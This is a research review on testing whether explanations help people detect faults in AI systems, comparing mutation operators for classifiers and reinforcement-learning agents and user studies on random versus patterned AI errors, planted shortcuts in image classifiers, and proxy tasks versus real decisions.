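### The price of realism

Every pre-training mutant requires a new round of training. Ahmed and colleagues cite one study in which post-training mutants took about 1/150 as long, and another in which a newer post-training tool produced mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime. In their own experiment, generating the pre-training mutants took days for some programs.

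Training time would have mattered to Dodge and colleagues, because training 24 agents one after another would take 86 days if each took as long as the slowest agent in their trial of other methods.

Researchers could avoid the question of realism by using real faults, but usable ones are scarce. Ahmed and colleagues report earlier findings that only 3.48% of GitHub issues and 2.93% of Stack Overflow posts about faults in deep learning were reproducible. Even in already curated collections, another team could reproduce only 52% of the faults. Ahmed and colleagues kept 86 of the 221 faults in their four collections, partly because they excluded programs that crashed or did something other than classification. Their benchmark therefore represents faults that make a classifier worse without crashing it, and explanations would probably be most useful for these faults.

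### From failed tests to what people notice

All 86 faults were in classifiers built with Keras, a software library for neural networks. A classifier's answer to each test input is either right or wrong. But in a board game, several moves may be equally good, and a poor move may do no harm if the opponent doesn't exploit it, so a mutant agent and an agent with a real fault could make different mistakes and still win equally often.

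The study also measured detection by tests, which differs from detection by people. A test set can contain thousands of inputs, each with a known answer, while a participant sees a few cases and may not know the right answer to any of them. If a fault affects 2% of inputs, someone who examines 20 random cases has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of seeing it.

In 1,191 test runs for *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with injecting faults into language-model agents. In 44 runs, an agent relied on false information and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these runs, so only those 17 can show that an agent ignored a timely correction.

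Explanations add a further difficulty because many of them show something about how a network reached its answer. Two classifiers could fail on the same pictures, with an IoU of 1, and still produce different saliency maps. One trained on mislabelled pictures might consistently highlight the wrong object, while one damaged by noise might highlight scattered patches. A participant could learn the first fault from the maps but not the second. Ahmed and colleagues leave open whether the most realistic operators work like the corresponding real faults or only have similar effects.

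Neither measure shows whether the failures form a pattern that a person could describe. In the invented example, the scores would be the same whether inputs A and B were both pictures taken at night or had nothing in common. The low scores of post-training mutants somewhat support the broader suspicion that these mutants are unrealistic, but do not show whether the mutants lack systematic errors, as Dodge and colleagues feared.

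### Faults for agents that learn from rewards

Game-playing agents often learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, developed a mutation tool for such agents. Some earlier mutation operators damaged trained agents directly, for example by removing a neuron, and were not based on records of real faults. Thomas and colleagues instead collected 2,787 items from GitHub and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and two people checked each one for a real fault. The final list had 48 types of fault.

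They derived 15 mutation operators from this list and implemented eight, leaving out those that would need new code for every task. One implemented operator shortens training. Another changes the discount factor, which determines how much an agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. The list also includes running too few simulated games when training a program such as the Go player AlphaGo Zero. The base agent in the ranking study ran ten random games per move, so it may have had a related weakness.

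Thomas and colleagues tested whether their mutants could be used to tell a demanding set of test situations from an easy one. The four tasks included balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. In the landing task, with one learning method, the easy set detected 8% of the mutants on average and the demanding set detected 73%. With mutants from an older tool, both sets detected 83%, so those mutants were of little use for comparing the sets. The difference between the sets was much smaller in the pole task, where, with one learning method, the easy set detected 66% of Thomas and colleagues' mutants and the demanding set 71%.

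These results show that the mutants are useful for judging tests. Thomas and colleagues did not compare the mutants' behaviour with that of agents containing the original faults, although Ahmed and colleagues made this kind of comparison for classifiers. The case that μPRL's mutants are realistic therefore depends on how the researchers chose the operators.

Even so, researchers could use μPRL to create the faultily trained agents for the comparison that Dodge and colleagues proposed. They would still need a tournament to establish the true order of the agents in each set, because some of the mutants that Thomas and colleagues trained failed less often than the originals.

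## Random and patterned AI errors: how people learn when to overrule the machine

Unrealistic errors would do little harm to a user study if people responded the same way to every pattern of errors. Few researchers have compared patterns of AI errors, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes, but some experiments have examined how people decide when to follow or overrule an AI.

### What a pattern is worth

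Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 cases and is wrong on 20 of them. A person working alone has a 70% chance of being right on each case. Someone who always follows the AI gets 80 answers right.

If all 20 errors fall in a recognisable group of 25 cases, the AI is right on only 5 cases in that group and on all 75 others. A person who overrules it throughout the group and follows it elsewhere can expect

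75 + 25 × 0.7 = 92.5 correct answers.

If the errors are random, any 25 cases contain 5 of them on average. Overruling the AI on 25 cases then gives

75 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.7 = 77.5 correct answers,

which is worse than always following it. Overruling pays only on a group of cases where the person is more accurate than the AI, and with random errors the AI is expected to be 80% accurate on every group the person could pick out.

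An explanation that reveals a pattern in the AI's errors is therefore useful only if the errors have one. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) is about explanations of this type, which tell users how well an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. Other explanations could help even with random errors, by exposing individual mistakes. If a saliency map let the person catch 10 of the 20 random errors with no false alarms, the expected score would be 80 + 10 × 0.7 = 87.

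### Learning where an AI fails on an assembly line

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn such a pattern from experience. Participants played a game in which objects of different colours, shapes and sizes passed along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Participants could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer.

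Participants earned 4 cents for accepting Marvin's recommendation if it was right, lost 16 cents if it was wrong, and earned nothing for computing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so participants could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could only use the feedback after each choice to learn when to trust Marvin.

If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. Accepting recommendations from an AI that made random errors on 20% of objects would therefore earn nothing on average. If the AI's errors all fell in a known group of 25 of the 100 objects, a participant could accept the other 75 recommendations and earn $3.00.

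A logical rule determined where Marvin erred. Under a simple rule, it might err on red squares, and under a more complex one, on red squares and small circles. Some features are easier to notice than others, so participants in the same condition got different rules of the same form, such as one for red squares and another for blue circles. The researchers hired 25 people per condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, leaving about 19 in each.

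Participants earned more with the simple rule than with the complex one. Their scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose, because there were more possible rules to consider. But for a given number of features, participants scored higher when the rule had more conditions, such as "small, red and square". Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific.

One participant's record shows how they learned when to overrule Marvin, who was wrong on all small circles. After a costly mistake, the participant began to overrule him on small red circles but kept accepting his advice on small blue ones. They worked out that colour was irrelevant only after further losses. They made most of their wrong choices before round 45, about halfway through the game.

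The researchers then made the errors less predictable. In the table, the chances of error come from the experiment, and the average earnings follow from the payoffs.

| Chance of error if the object fits the rule | Chance of error if it does not | Average earnings from accepting, if it fits | Average earnings from accepting, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents |
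| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent |

In every row, the best policy is to compute if the object fits the rule and accept if it does not. The share of participants who made the right choice rose towards 100% over time in the first three conditions but stayed close to 50% in the last.

This failure is striking because the pattern in the last condition was still strong. Errors were more than five times as likely on objects that fitted the rule, and someone who knew the rule would have chosen correctly about 85% of the time. It seems that a few errors outside the rule can stop people from learning a useful pattern. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) also reports that scores fell as errors became more random, and fell much further when errors could occur on both sides of the rule. Scores are weaker evidence of poor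 learning, though, because errors outside the rule reduce what even a fully informed participant can earn.

The 2019 results have other limits. The paper presents them mainly in charts, without significance tests. Dropping the lowest scorers was meant to remove careless participants, but it would also have removed careful ones who never found the pattern, so the success rates are probably too high. No condition had completely random errors, and no participants saw an explanation.

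### Finding a pattern in real material

Coloured shapes make a pattern unusually easy to describe. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), users judged whether videos of blood vessels showed a blockage, with help from an AI. Some users had an AI tuned to favour accuracy on blocked vessels, and others had one tuned to favour accuracy on flowing vessels. Afterwards, 72% of users said they didn't know, or weren't sure they knew, what types of errors the AI made. Of the 33 people whose AI favoured one type of vessel, 21 thought it made equal numbers of errors on both. A real pattern in the AI's errors may therefore make no difference to users who don't notice it.

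Experts may start with more accurate expectations of the software. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied 18 clinicians who spent about eight hours each matching terms in medical notes to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The software suggested ten labels for each term, and the researchers varied the quality of the suggestions. The clinicians usually knew when to search for a better label. But when they expected the software to suggest the right label and it didn't, they accepted a poor substitute.

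This complicates the use of random errors with experienced users. Random errors will sometimes fall on cases where these users have good reason to trust the system, so the users may miss random errors more often than the system's usual ones.

### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool that draws diagrams from text instructions. Before seeing each result, participants looked at a sketch and the instructions and predicted whether the tool would succeed. It failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex, depending on the group.

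Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing their own instructions and earning 50 cents for each success. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more because they are more surprising. An exploratory analysis found this effect in one subgroup, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI and who had seen five errors.

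These results do not contradict the 2019 study, because average bids cannot show whether participants learned where the tool fails. Someone who learned that it fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and someone who learned the opposite should do the reverse. The new diagrams included two easier ones, four of medium difficulty and two harder ones, so the two groups' average bids could be the same. Comparing bids for simple and complex diagrams within each group would be more informative, and Anthis and colleagues have published the data needed to do this.

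The study limits what one can infer from the 2019 result. An error pattern may affect when people use an AI without much changing how often they use it, so a study that measures only overall use could miss this effect. Both groups also saw patterned errors, and Anthis and colleagues leave randomly distributed errors to future work. They expect that patterns people find hard to notice would reduce use more than patterns that are merely surprising.

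### An AI that is good at one task and bad at another

In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to act as farmers and use sunshine, temperature and wind speed to predict how much water two invented crops needed. Participants received a hint to focus on wind and ignore temperature for the easy crop, but had to work out the relationship themselves for the hard one.

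Participants first studied 20 past rounds, with the AI's predictions and errors, and made ten practice predictions. In each of the ten paid rounds, they then chose for each crop whether to use their own prediction or delegate to the AI, whose prediction they could not see. Depending on the group, the AI was as accurate as possible on both crops or made large additional errors on one of them.

The water needs also varied unpredictably, which Erlei and colleagues call random error. In half of the groups, this error was small and occurred in every round. In the others, it was absent in 80% of rounds and could be large in the rest. The table shows how often people delegated a crop to the AI when it was as accurate as possible for that crop.

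| Crop delegated | Random variation | AI accurate on both crops | AI poor on the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, occasional | 71% | 82% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in the third row. In the first two rows, people used the AI less on the easy crop because of its errors on the hard one, although its accuracy on the easy crop had not changed. This violates choice independence, the principle that a decision about one task should not depend on performance in an unrelated task. It fits a finding in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. However, errors in one area do not always reduce trust in another.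 The last row shows the opposite effect, which surprised Erlei and colleagues.

The study partly supports the 2019 result. When the AI was poor on the easy crop, only 10% to 20% of the people who could outperform it relied on it there, but participants in these groups still delegated the hard crop in most rounds. They had learned a simple pattern, using the crop to decide when to trust the AI. The result is limited because what people learned about one crop also affected how they treated the other. In a study of explanations, faults injected into one part of a system could therefore change how participants treat its sound parts.

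The comparison of error types is less relevant to the 2019 result than its name suggests, because random variation in water needs affects people and AI alike and isn't a fault in the AI. When the AI was accurate on both crops, the type of variation did not significantly affect delegation in the main analysis. After the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk and numerical ability, they found that people delegated the hard crop more often when the variation was small and constant, apparently because people were less confident in their own predictions.

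Some of the AI's systematic errors were also partly random. In one version, the AI made a large additional error on the affected crop in half of the rounds, and the weather did not indicate which half. Participants could learn which crop to predict themselves, but not which of the AI's predictions for that crop would be wrong.

### How random errors can distort a test of explanations

A study with random errors can understate the value of an explanation that shows where an AI fails. In the example of 100 cases, such an explanation could raise a person's score from 80 to 92.5 if the errors were patterned, but if they were random, there would be no pattern for it to show.

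When errors are random, an explanation that merely persuades people to trust the AI can look better than it should. Always following the AI is then the best policy in the example, so persuading someone not to overrule it on 25 arbitrary cases raises their score from 77.5 to 80. If the errors were patterned, a person who already knew the pattern would get 12.5 fewer answers right after the same persuasion.

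Researchers can detect mere persuasion if they report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. People in one condition followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of incorrect advice. In another condition, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The second group relied on the AI more but was no better at telling good advice from bad.

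Random errors can also exaggerate the benefit of catching a mistake. They fall on easy and difficult cases alike, whereas real errors may be concentrated in cases that people also find difficult. If the person in the example were right on only 20% of the cases in the AI's weak group, overruling the AI there would give 75 + 25 × 0.2 = 80 correct answers, no more than always following it.

The choice of wrong answer also matters. The simulated AI in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) recommended one of seven exercises. For its errors, the researchers had it choose a plausible alternative because they thought a random one would be too obvious to participants. Obvious errors inflate the detection rate, and an explanation can add little if people notice the errors without it.

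The experiments with Marvin, the diagrams and the crops all used artificial errors too. They can show how people respond to a pattern researchers designed, but not whether real systems' errors form patterns clear enough to learn. Bansal and colleagues point out that an AI may use information its users cannot see, so an error with a consistent cause can look random to them.

In the ranking study, participants judged each agent as a whole and never overruled a move. A recognisable weakness could have helped them rank an agent, but they had no use for knowing when to distrust it.

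## Planted faults in image classifiers: can people find them with explanations?

Random noise gives researchers little control over the kind of fault they get, but they can instead plant a kind seen in practice. A common one is the shortcut, or spurious correlation, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite a hip-fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner used.

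Shortcuts enter a model through its training data, and faults introduced before training were the more realistic kind in the Göttingen comparison. Shortcuts also cause errors that follow a pattern, which users can learn to expect. For example, the hip-fracture network would probably start to fail when a hospital changed its scanners.

### Four faults and their heat maps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, published two years earlier, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model, or the inputs it receives after training. They planted four faults and checked by computer whether explanations reflected them.

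Two of the faults were in the training data. For the shortcut, the researchers placed every bird on a sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest. The trained network then sorted pictures of empty sky and forest into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. For the second fault, they mislabelled 10% of the training pictures. To damage a model, they reset a trained network's weights to random values, one layer after another. Of the four faults, this is the closest to the noise in the ranking study. For the input fault, they gave networks pictures unlike their training data, such as clothes for a network trained on handwritten digits.

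The explanations were saliency maps, also called heat maps, and the user study included three types. Gradient measures how strongly the network's output *F* responds to a tiny change in each pixel of the picture *x*. SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients on the way from a black picture *x*₀ to the real one:

(x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x] dα.

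The first factor is zero wherever the picture is black, so a black patch gets no score however much it matters.

The researchers compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the classifier with the shortcut, maps from all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a map of the background alone. Against a stricter reference map, which spread all the importance evenly over the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.08, so most of the maps did show the shortcut.

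The explanation maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. When one network was trained with a picture's correct label and another with the wrong label, their maps for that picture had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. Some methods also produced nearly the same map after the researchers reset the network's later layers, so those maps could not reveal the damage.

### Would you sell this classifier?

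In the user study, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. Participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the classifier's predictions and heat maps, and rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason, either from a list or in their own words.

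The classifier had to recognise ten breeds, and the researchers planted some of the faults differently from before. The table gives the median ratings where the paper states them, in the order Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients. The third column follows from how each fault works.

| Fault | How the researchers made it | Predictions on the screen | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | Mostly right | 4, 4, 3 |
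| Shortcut | A separate background for each breed | Mostly right | 2, 2, 3 |
| Wrong labels | Random labels on all training pictures | Mostly wrong | 1, 2, 1 |
| Damaged model | Random weights in the last layer | Mostly wrong | Participants rejected it |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Breeds absent from training | Always wrong | Participants rejected it |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants relied mainly on the predictions and failed to identify faulty models from the heat maps. Participants did rely mainly on the predictions for three of the faults, but the design made this likely. With ten breeds to choose from, a classifier trained on random labels should be right only about one time in ten, and a classifier never trained on a breed cannot identify it. Anyone who knows dog breeds could therefore reject these models without looking at a heat map.

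The shortcut is the only fault that tests the maps, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the predictions were right. Here the maps did make a difference. The average rating fell from 3.88 for the sound classifier to 2.35 for the faulty one with Gradient, and from 3.77 to 1.98 with SmoothGrad. With Integrated Gradients it rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.05. Correct predictions and odd backgrounds cannot explain the low ratings with Gradient and SmoothGrad, because the same classifier received a middling rating with Integrated Gradients. With all three maps, most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected.

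With two of the three maps, many people noticed the shortcut, although some still recommended the classifier, so it is too strong to say that participants "failed to identify defective models". The wording of the question may partly explain those recommendations, since a person can see that a classifier uses the background and still think it good enough to sell. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the maps improved on predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people might depend less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

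### A fault nobody has suspected

People in the 2020 study could find the shortcut partly because dogs and backgrounds are easy to tell apart. The 2022 study examined a harder case, in which an engineer receives a network that is meant to detect arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The question was whether an explanation could alert her to the problem when she didn't know that the tag mattered.

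The researchers planted three shortcuts in networks for two medical tasks and for dog breeds: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each accompanied only one answer. In one medical task, for instance, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and calculated

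score = P(network now chooses the shortcut's class | it did not choose that class before).

They called a network faulty if this score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts.

The study compared heat maps with two other types of explanation. In concept activation, a tester collects pictures that share a feature, such as a tag, and measures how strongly that feature pushes the network towards an answer. Training point ranking lists the training pictures that most affected the network's error on a given picture.

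When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps usually highlighted the tag and the stripes, but not the blur. In the dog task, maps from networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blur, the scores were between 0.29 and 0.35.

The maps also highlighted the tag for sound networks that ignored it. These maps still scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to the same ideal map. With Gradient, the sound network's map was closer to the ideal (0.76) than the faulty network's (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

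A suspected fault is a weaker test of an explanation than an unsuspected one, even when the fault is the same. Someone who suspects the tag can choose pictures that contain it, look at the explanation for the right answer class and ignore everything else. Each of the three methods requires such a choice. Concept activation measures only the features a tester thinks of, and the ranking of training pictures reveals a tag only if the tester starts from a tagged picture.

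False alarms make the difference larger. Suppose a network uses one of 50 features that it should not use. An explanation flags that feature 90% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A tester who suspects the right feature needs one check, which succeeds 90% of the time. A tester who has to check all 50 can expect 0.9 correct flags and 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

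Someone who suspects the tag can also test it without an explanation, by pasting it onto other pictures and seeing whether the answers change, as the researchers did to calculate their score. Explanations would be most valuable for faults that nobody has suspected, but these methods did worst on those faults.

### What a warning changed

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people the same question about releasing a dog classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. One group was told about possible shortcuts, but not the other. This time some participants saw only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

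| Explanation | Sound, unwarned | Sound, warned | Faulty, unwarned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and shown concept activation gave the faulty classifier a median rating below the midpoint. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. This conclusion follows if an effective explanation must lead people to reject the classifier. But unwarned participants shown SmoothGrad or concept activation rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful without giving them enough information to reject the classifier. The warning alone did not help, since warned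 participants without explanations rated the faulty classifier 4.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, stating in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods. A computed score can show that an explanation contains a sign of the fault, but not that a person would notice it.

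No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat either experiment directly, and these newer studies tend to tell participants what to look for. In the study for *DEXTER* (2025), a method that describes a classifier's behaviour in words, 100 online workers read reports on classifiers trained with and without a gender bias and rated how well each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. The instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explain shortcuts with the example of a wolf detector that looks for snow, and tell participants that their list of concepts includes some potentially spurious ones. Both studies test suspected faults, so they don't change the main result from 2022.

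### Errors in the explanation itself

When someone misses a planted fault, either the explanation didn't show it or the person didn't use what it showed. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by injecting errors into the explanation and leaving the AI unchanged.

Their 200 participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one Class A or Class B. Every line contained a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) that covered 15% of its length, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map highlighted where to look, but not whether the feature was a peak or a valley. In the four groups, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the real feature, and any remainder covered the stretch beside it. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Random guessing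 would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%, perhaps because people were already close to guessing.

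The averages obscure large differences between participants. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. A correct explanation was therefore not enough for about half of the people who had one. This matters for the earlier studies, where a missed fault could easily be mistaken for a failure of the explanation.

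Participants also rated their own understanding. In the fully correct group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the group at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although those two groups could barely predict it. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with participants' accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), and mostly hardly at all otherwise. Asking participants only whether they understood would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

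The experiment used no trained model. The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance and made them always correct, so an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the task. This does not hold when a model relies on a shortcut, because an accurate heat map then highlights the hospital tag, which is the wrong place to look for arthritis. Baer and colleagues suggest studying this by varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

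The experiment also injected only one kind of error, moving the highlight left or right at random, so participants could not learn to correct for it. If the highlight had always moved left, an attentive person could have learned to look further right, and accuracy might have fallen much less. Real methods may have a consistent bias like this, or may scatter their highlights in ways the experiment did not test. Since every group had a heat map, the near-chance results could mean either that poor explanations are useless or that they mislead people.

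*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that explanations can mislead. In the study, 160 people classified buildings by architectural style with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with AI advice plus a correct or incorrect explanation. Incorrect explanations made people perform worse even when the advice was right, and the harm continued when they later classified buildings without the AI. Unlike the task with the wavy lines, this one let people use their own knowledge and eyesight.

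### Clean, single and visible

The main argument for planting faults is that researchers know the right answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this case for text classifiers, where researchers can insert a telltale word, verify that the model uses it and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Asking people which words they consider important can't supply the right answer, because the model may use different words. Planted shortcuts also resemble faults found in hospitals, while nobody has shown that noise in the weights does.

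But researchers choose faults they can control. In the 2020 user study, every breed had its own background in every training picture, a far more regular link than ordinary photographs would contain. The 2022 study left out networks with scores between 0.1 and 0.85, which use a shortcut some of the time and may well be the most common kind in practice. Each faulty network also had only one planted shortcut, whereas a network in practical use may have several that partly hide each other. The choice of fault also affects the conclusion, because heat maps would have looked like a fairly reliable way to confirm a suspicion if the researchers had tested only tags and stripes, and not blur.

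If planted faults are easier to find than real ones, failing to find them is more informative than finding them. People who overlook a tag in the corner will probably overlook something subtler. But a radiologist with weeks to examine a system may notice what an online participant misses in a few minutes. Andrews's finding that hand-planted software faults seemed harder to detect than real ones also casts doubt on the premise that planted faults are easier to find.

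People can find planted faults. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment that again used a single, complete fault. An agent played the game Space Invaders but could not see the position of its own ship. Non-experts already identified the flaw 57% of the time before the explanation, and 90% after seeing altered game screens on which the agent would have acted differently.

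Rachum and colleagues plan a benchmark with less obvious faults, drawn partly from catalogues of real ones. One agent will undervalue later rewards, another will receive temperatures 5°C too high, and a third will have trained on summer weather but work in winter. A language model will try to repair each agent using an explanation, and the score will be the repaired agent's performance. For comparison, the model will also try with no explanation and with a plain description of the fault. This would measure whether an explanation leads to a working repair, though researchers would still have to test whether explanations that help a language model also help people.

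## Predicting the AI's answer or making a decision: the proxy-task experiments

In the wavy-line experiment, people predicted an AI's answer. Outside the laboratory, people more often see the AI's recommendation and make their own decision. Researchers who use prediction as a proxy task assume that explanations that work well for predicting will also work well for deciding. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this assumption by using the same two types of explanation with both tasks.

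### Judging the fat on a plate

Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers had fixed its outputs in advance. One type of explanation, which they call inductive, showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar, so people had to generalise from examples. The other type, which they call deductive, listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, so people started from general facts about those foods. Participants who saw explanations got examples for half of the photographs and ingredient lists for the other half.

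The AI was right 75% of the time. An attentive person could sometimes see why it was wrong, for instance when the list included avocados and bacon but the plate held apples and beets.

In the proxy study, 183 people recruited through Mechanical Turk saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision study, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no AI.

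| Study | Result | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy | Correct predictions when the AI erred | 40% | 41% |
| Proxy | People who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Decision | Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision | People who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |

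Most people preferred the examples in the proxy study and the ingredient lists in the decision study. Trust followed the same pattern. The change in preference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 25-point difference between the studies is about 3.6 times its standard error.

Each question in the decision study had two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly when the AI was wrong had rejected its recommendation. People did this significantly more often with the examples, even though most of them liked that type of explanation less.

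### From one task to another

A designer who had run only the proxy study would have learned little about the decision task. Prediction scores were the same for both explanations, even on the AI's errors, so they did not show that examples would help people reject bad advice. Participants in the proxy study also said they preferred the explanation that most people in the decision study did not want.

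Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. The proxy task directs people to the explanation, whereas in the decision task they can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the proxy study found the ingredient lists slightly more demanding than the examples, which may be why they preferred the examples. In the decision study, people may have relied on the AI to avoid the effort of checking the lists.

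The results partly fit this account. With ingredient lists, people followed the recommendation in about

0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 52% = 74% of cases,

compared with 68% for examples. However, the researchers did not measure how much attention anyone paid to the explanations, so the cause remains uncertain.

The researchers also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the proxy study. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them, and so acted as cognitive forcing, which makes people reason before they accept advice. If so, thinking aloud, a routine research method, could change a study's result as much as the choice of task does.

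This group differed from the online workers in other ways, which could also explain its preferences. Its members tended to agree with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result. The group had only 11 people, so this is weak evidence against the main finding, but it is a reason not to treat examples as generally better for catching errors.

### From what people say to what they achieve

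People in the decision study trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when its explanations were ingredient lists, but they caught fewer of its errors. Choosing an explanation based on their questionnaire answers would therefore have favoured the one that was worse for catching errors.

It would not necessarily have lowered overall accuracy. Combining the rates in the table gives about 74% correct decisions with examples and 73% with ingredient lists, and the difference is not statistically significant. Examples gained 15 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lost 3 when it was right. If these rates stayed the same for an AI with error rate *e*, the two explanations would be equally good when

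15*e* = 3(1 − *e*), so *e* = 1/6.

Ingredient lists would do better if the AI erred less often than that. The 3-point loss could be due to chance, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but which type of explanation works best may depend on how reliable the AI is.

Ratings and performance sometimes agreed. People who saw explanations along with the recommendation trusted the AI more and made more correct decisions than those who saw only the recommendation (74% against 68%). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* likewise reports that scores on a questionnaire about transparency, usability and simulatability (how well people can anticipate the system) correlated with performance. People who gave higher ratings therefore tended to do better, but this correlation does not show that choosing the explanation with the higher average rating would improve performance.

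### How far the nutrition result reaches

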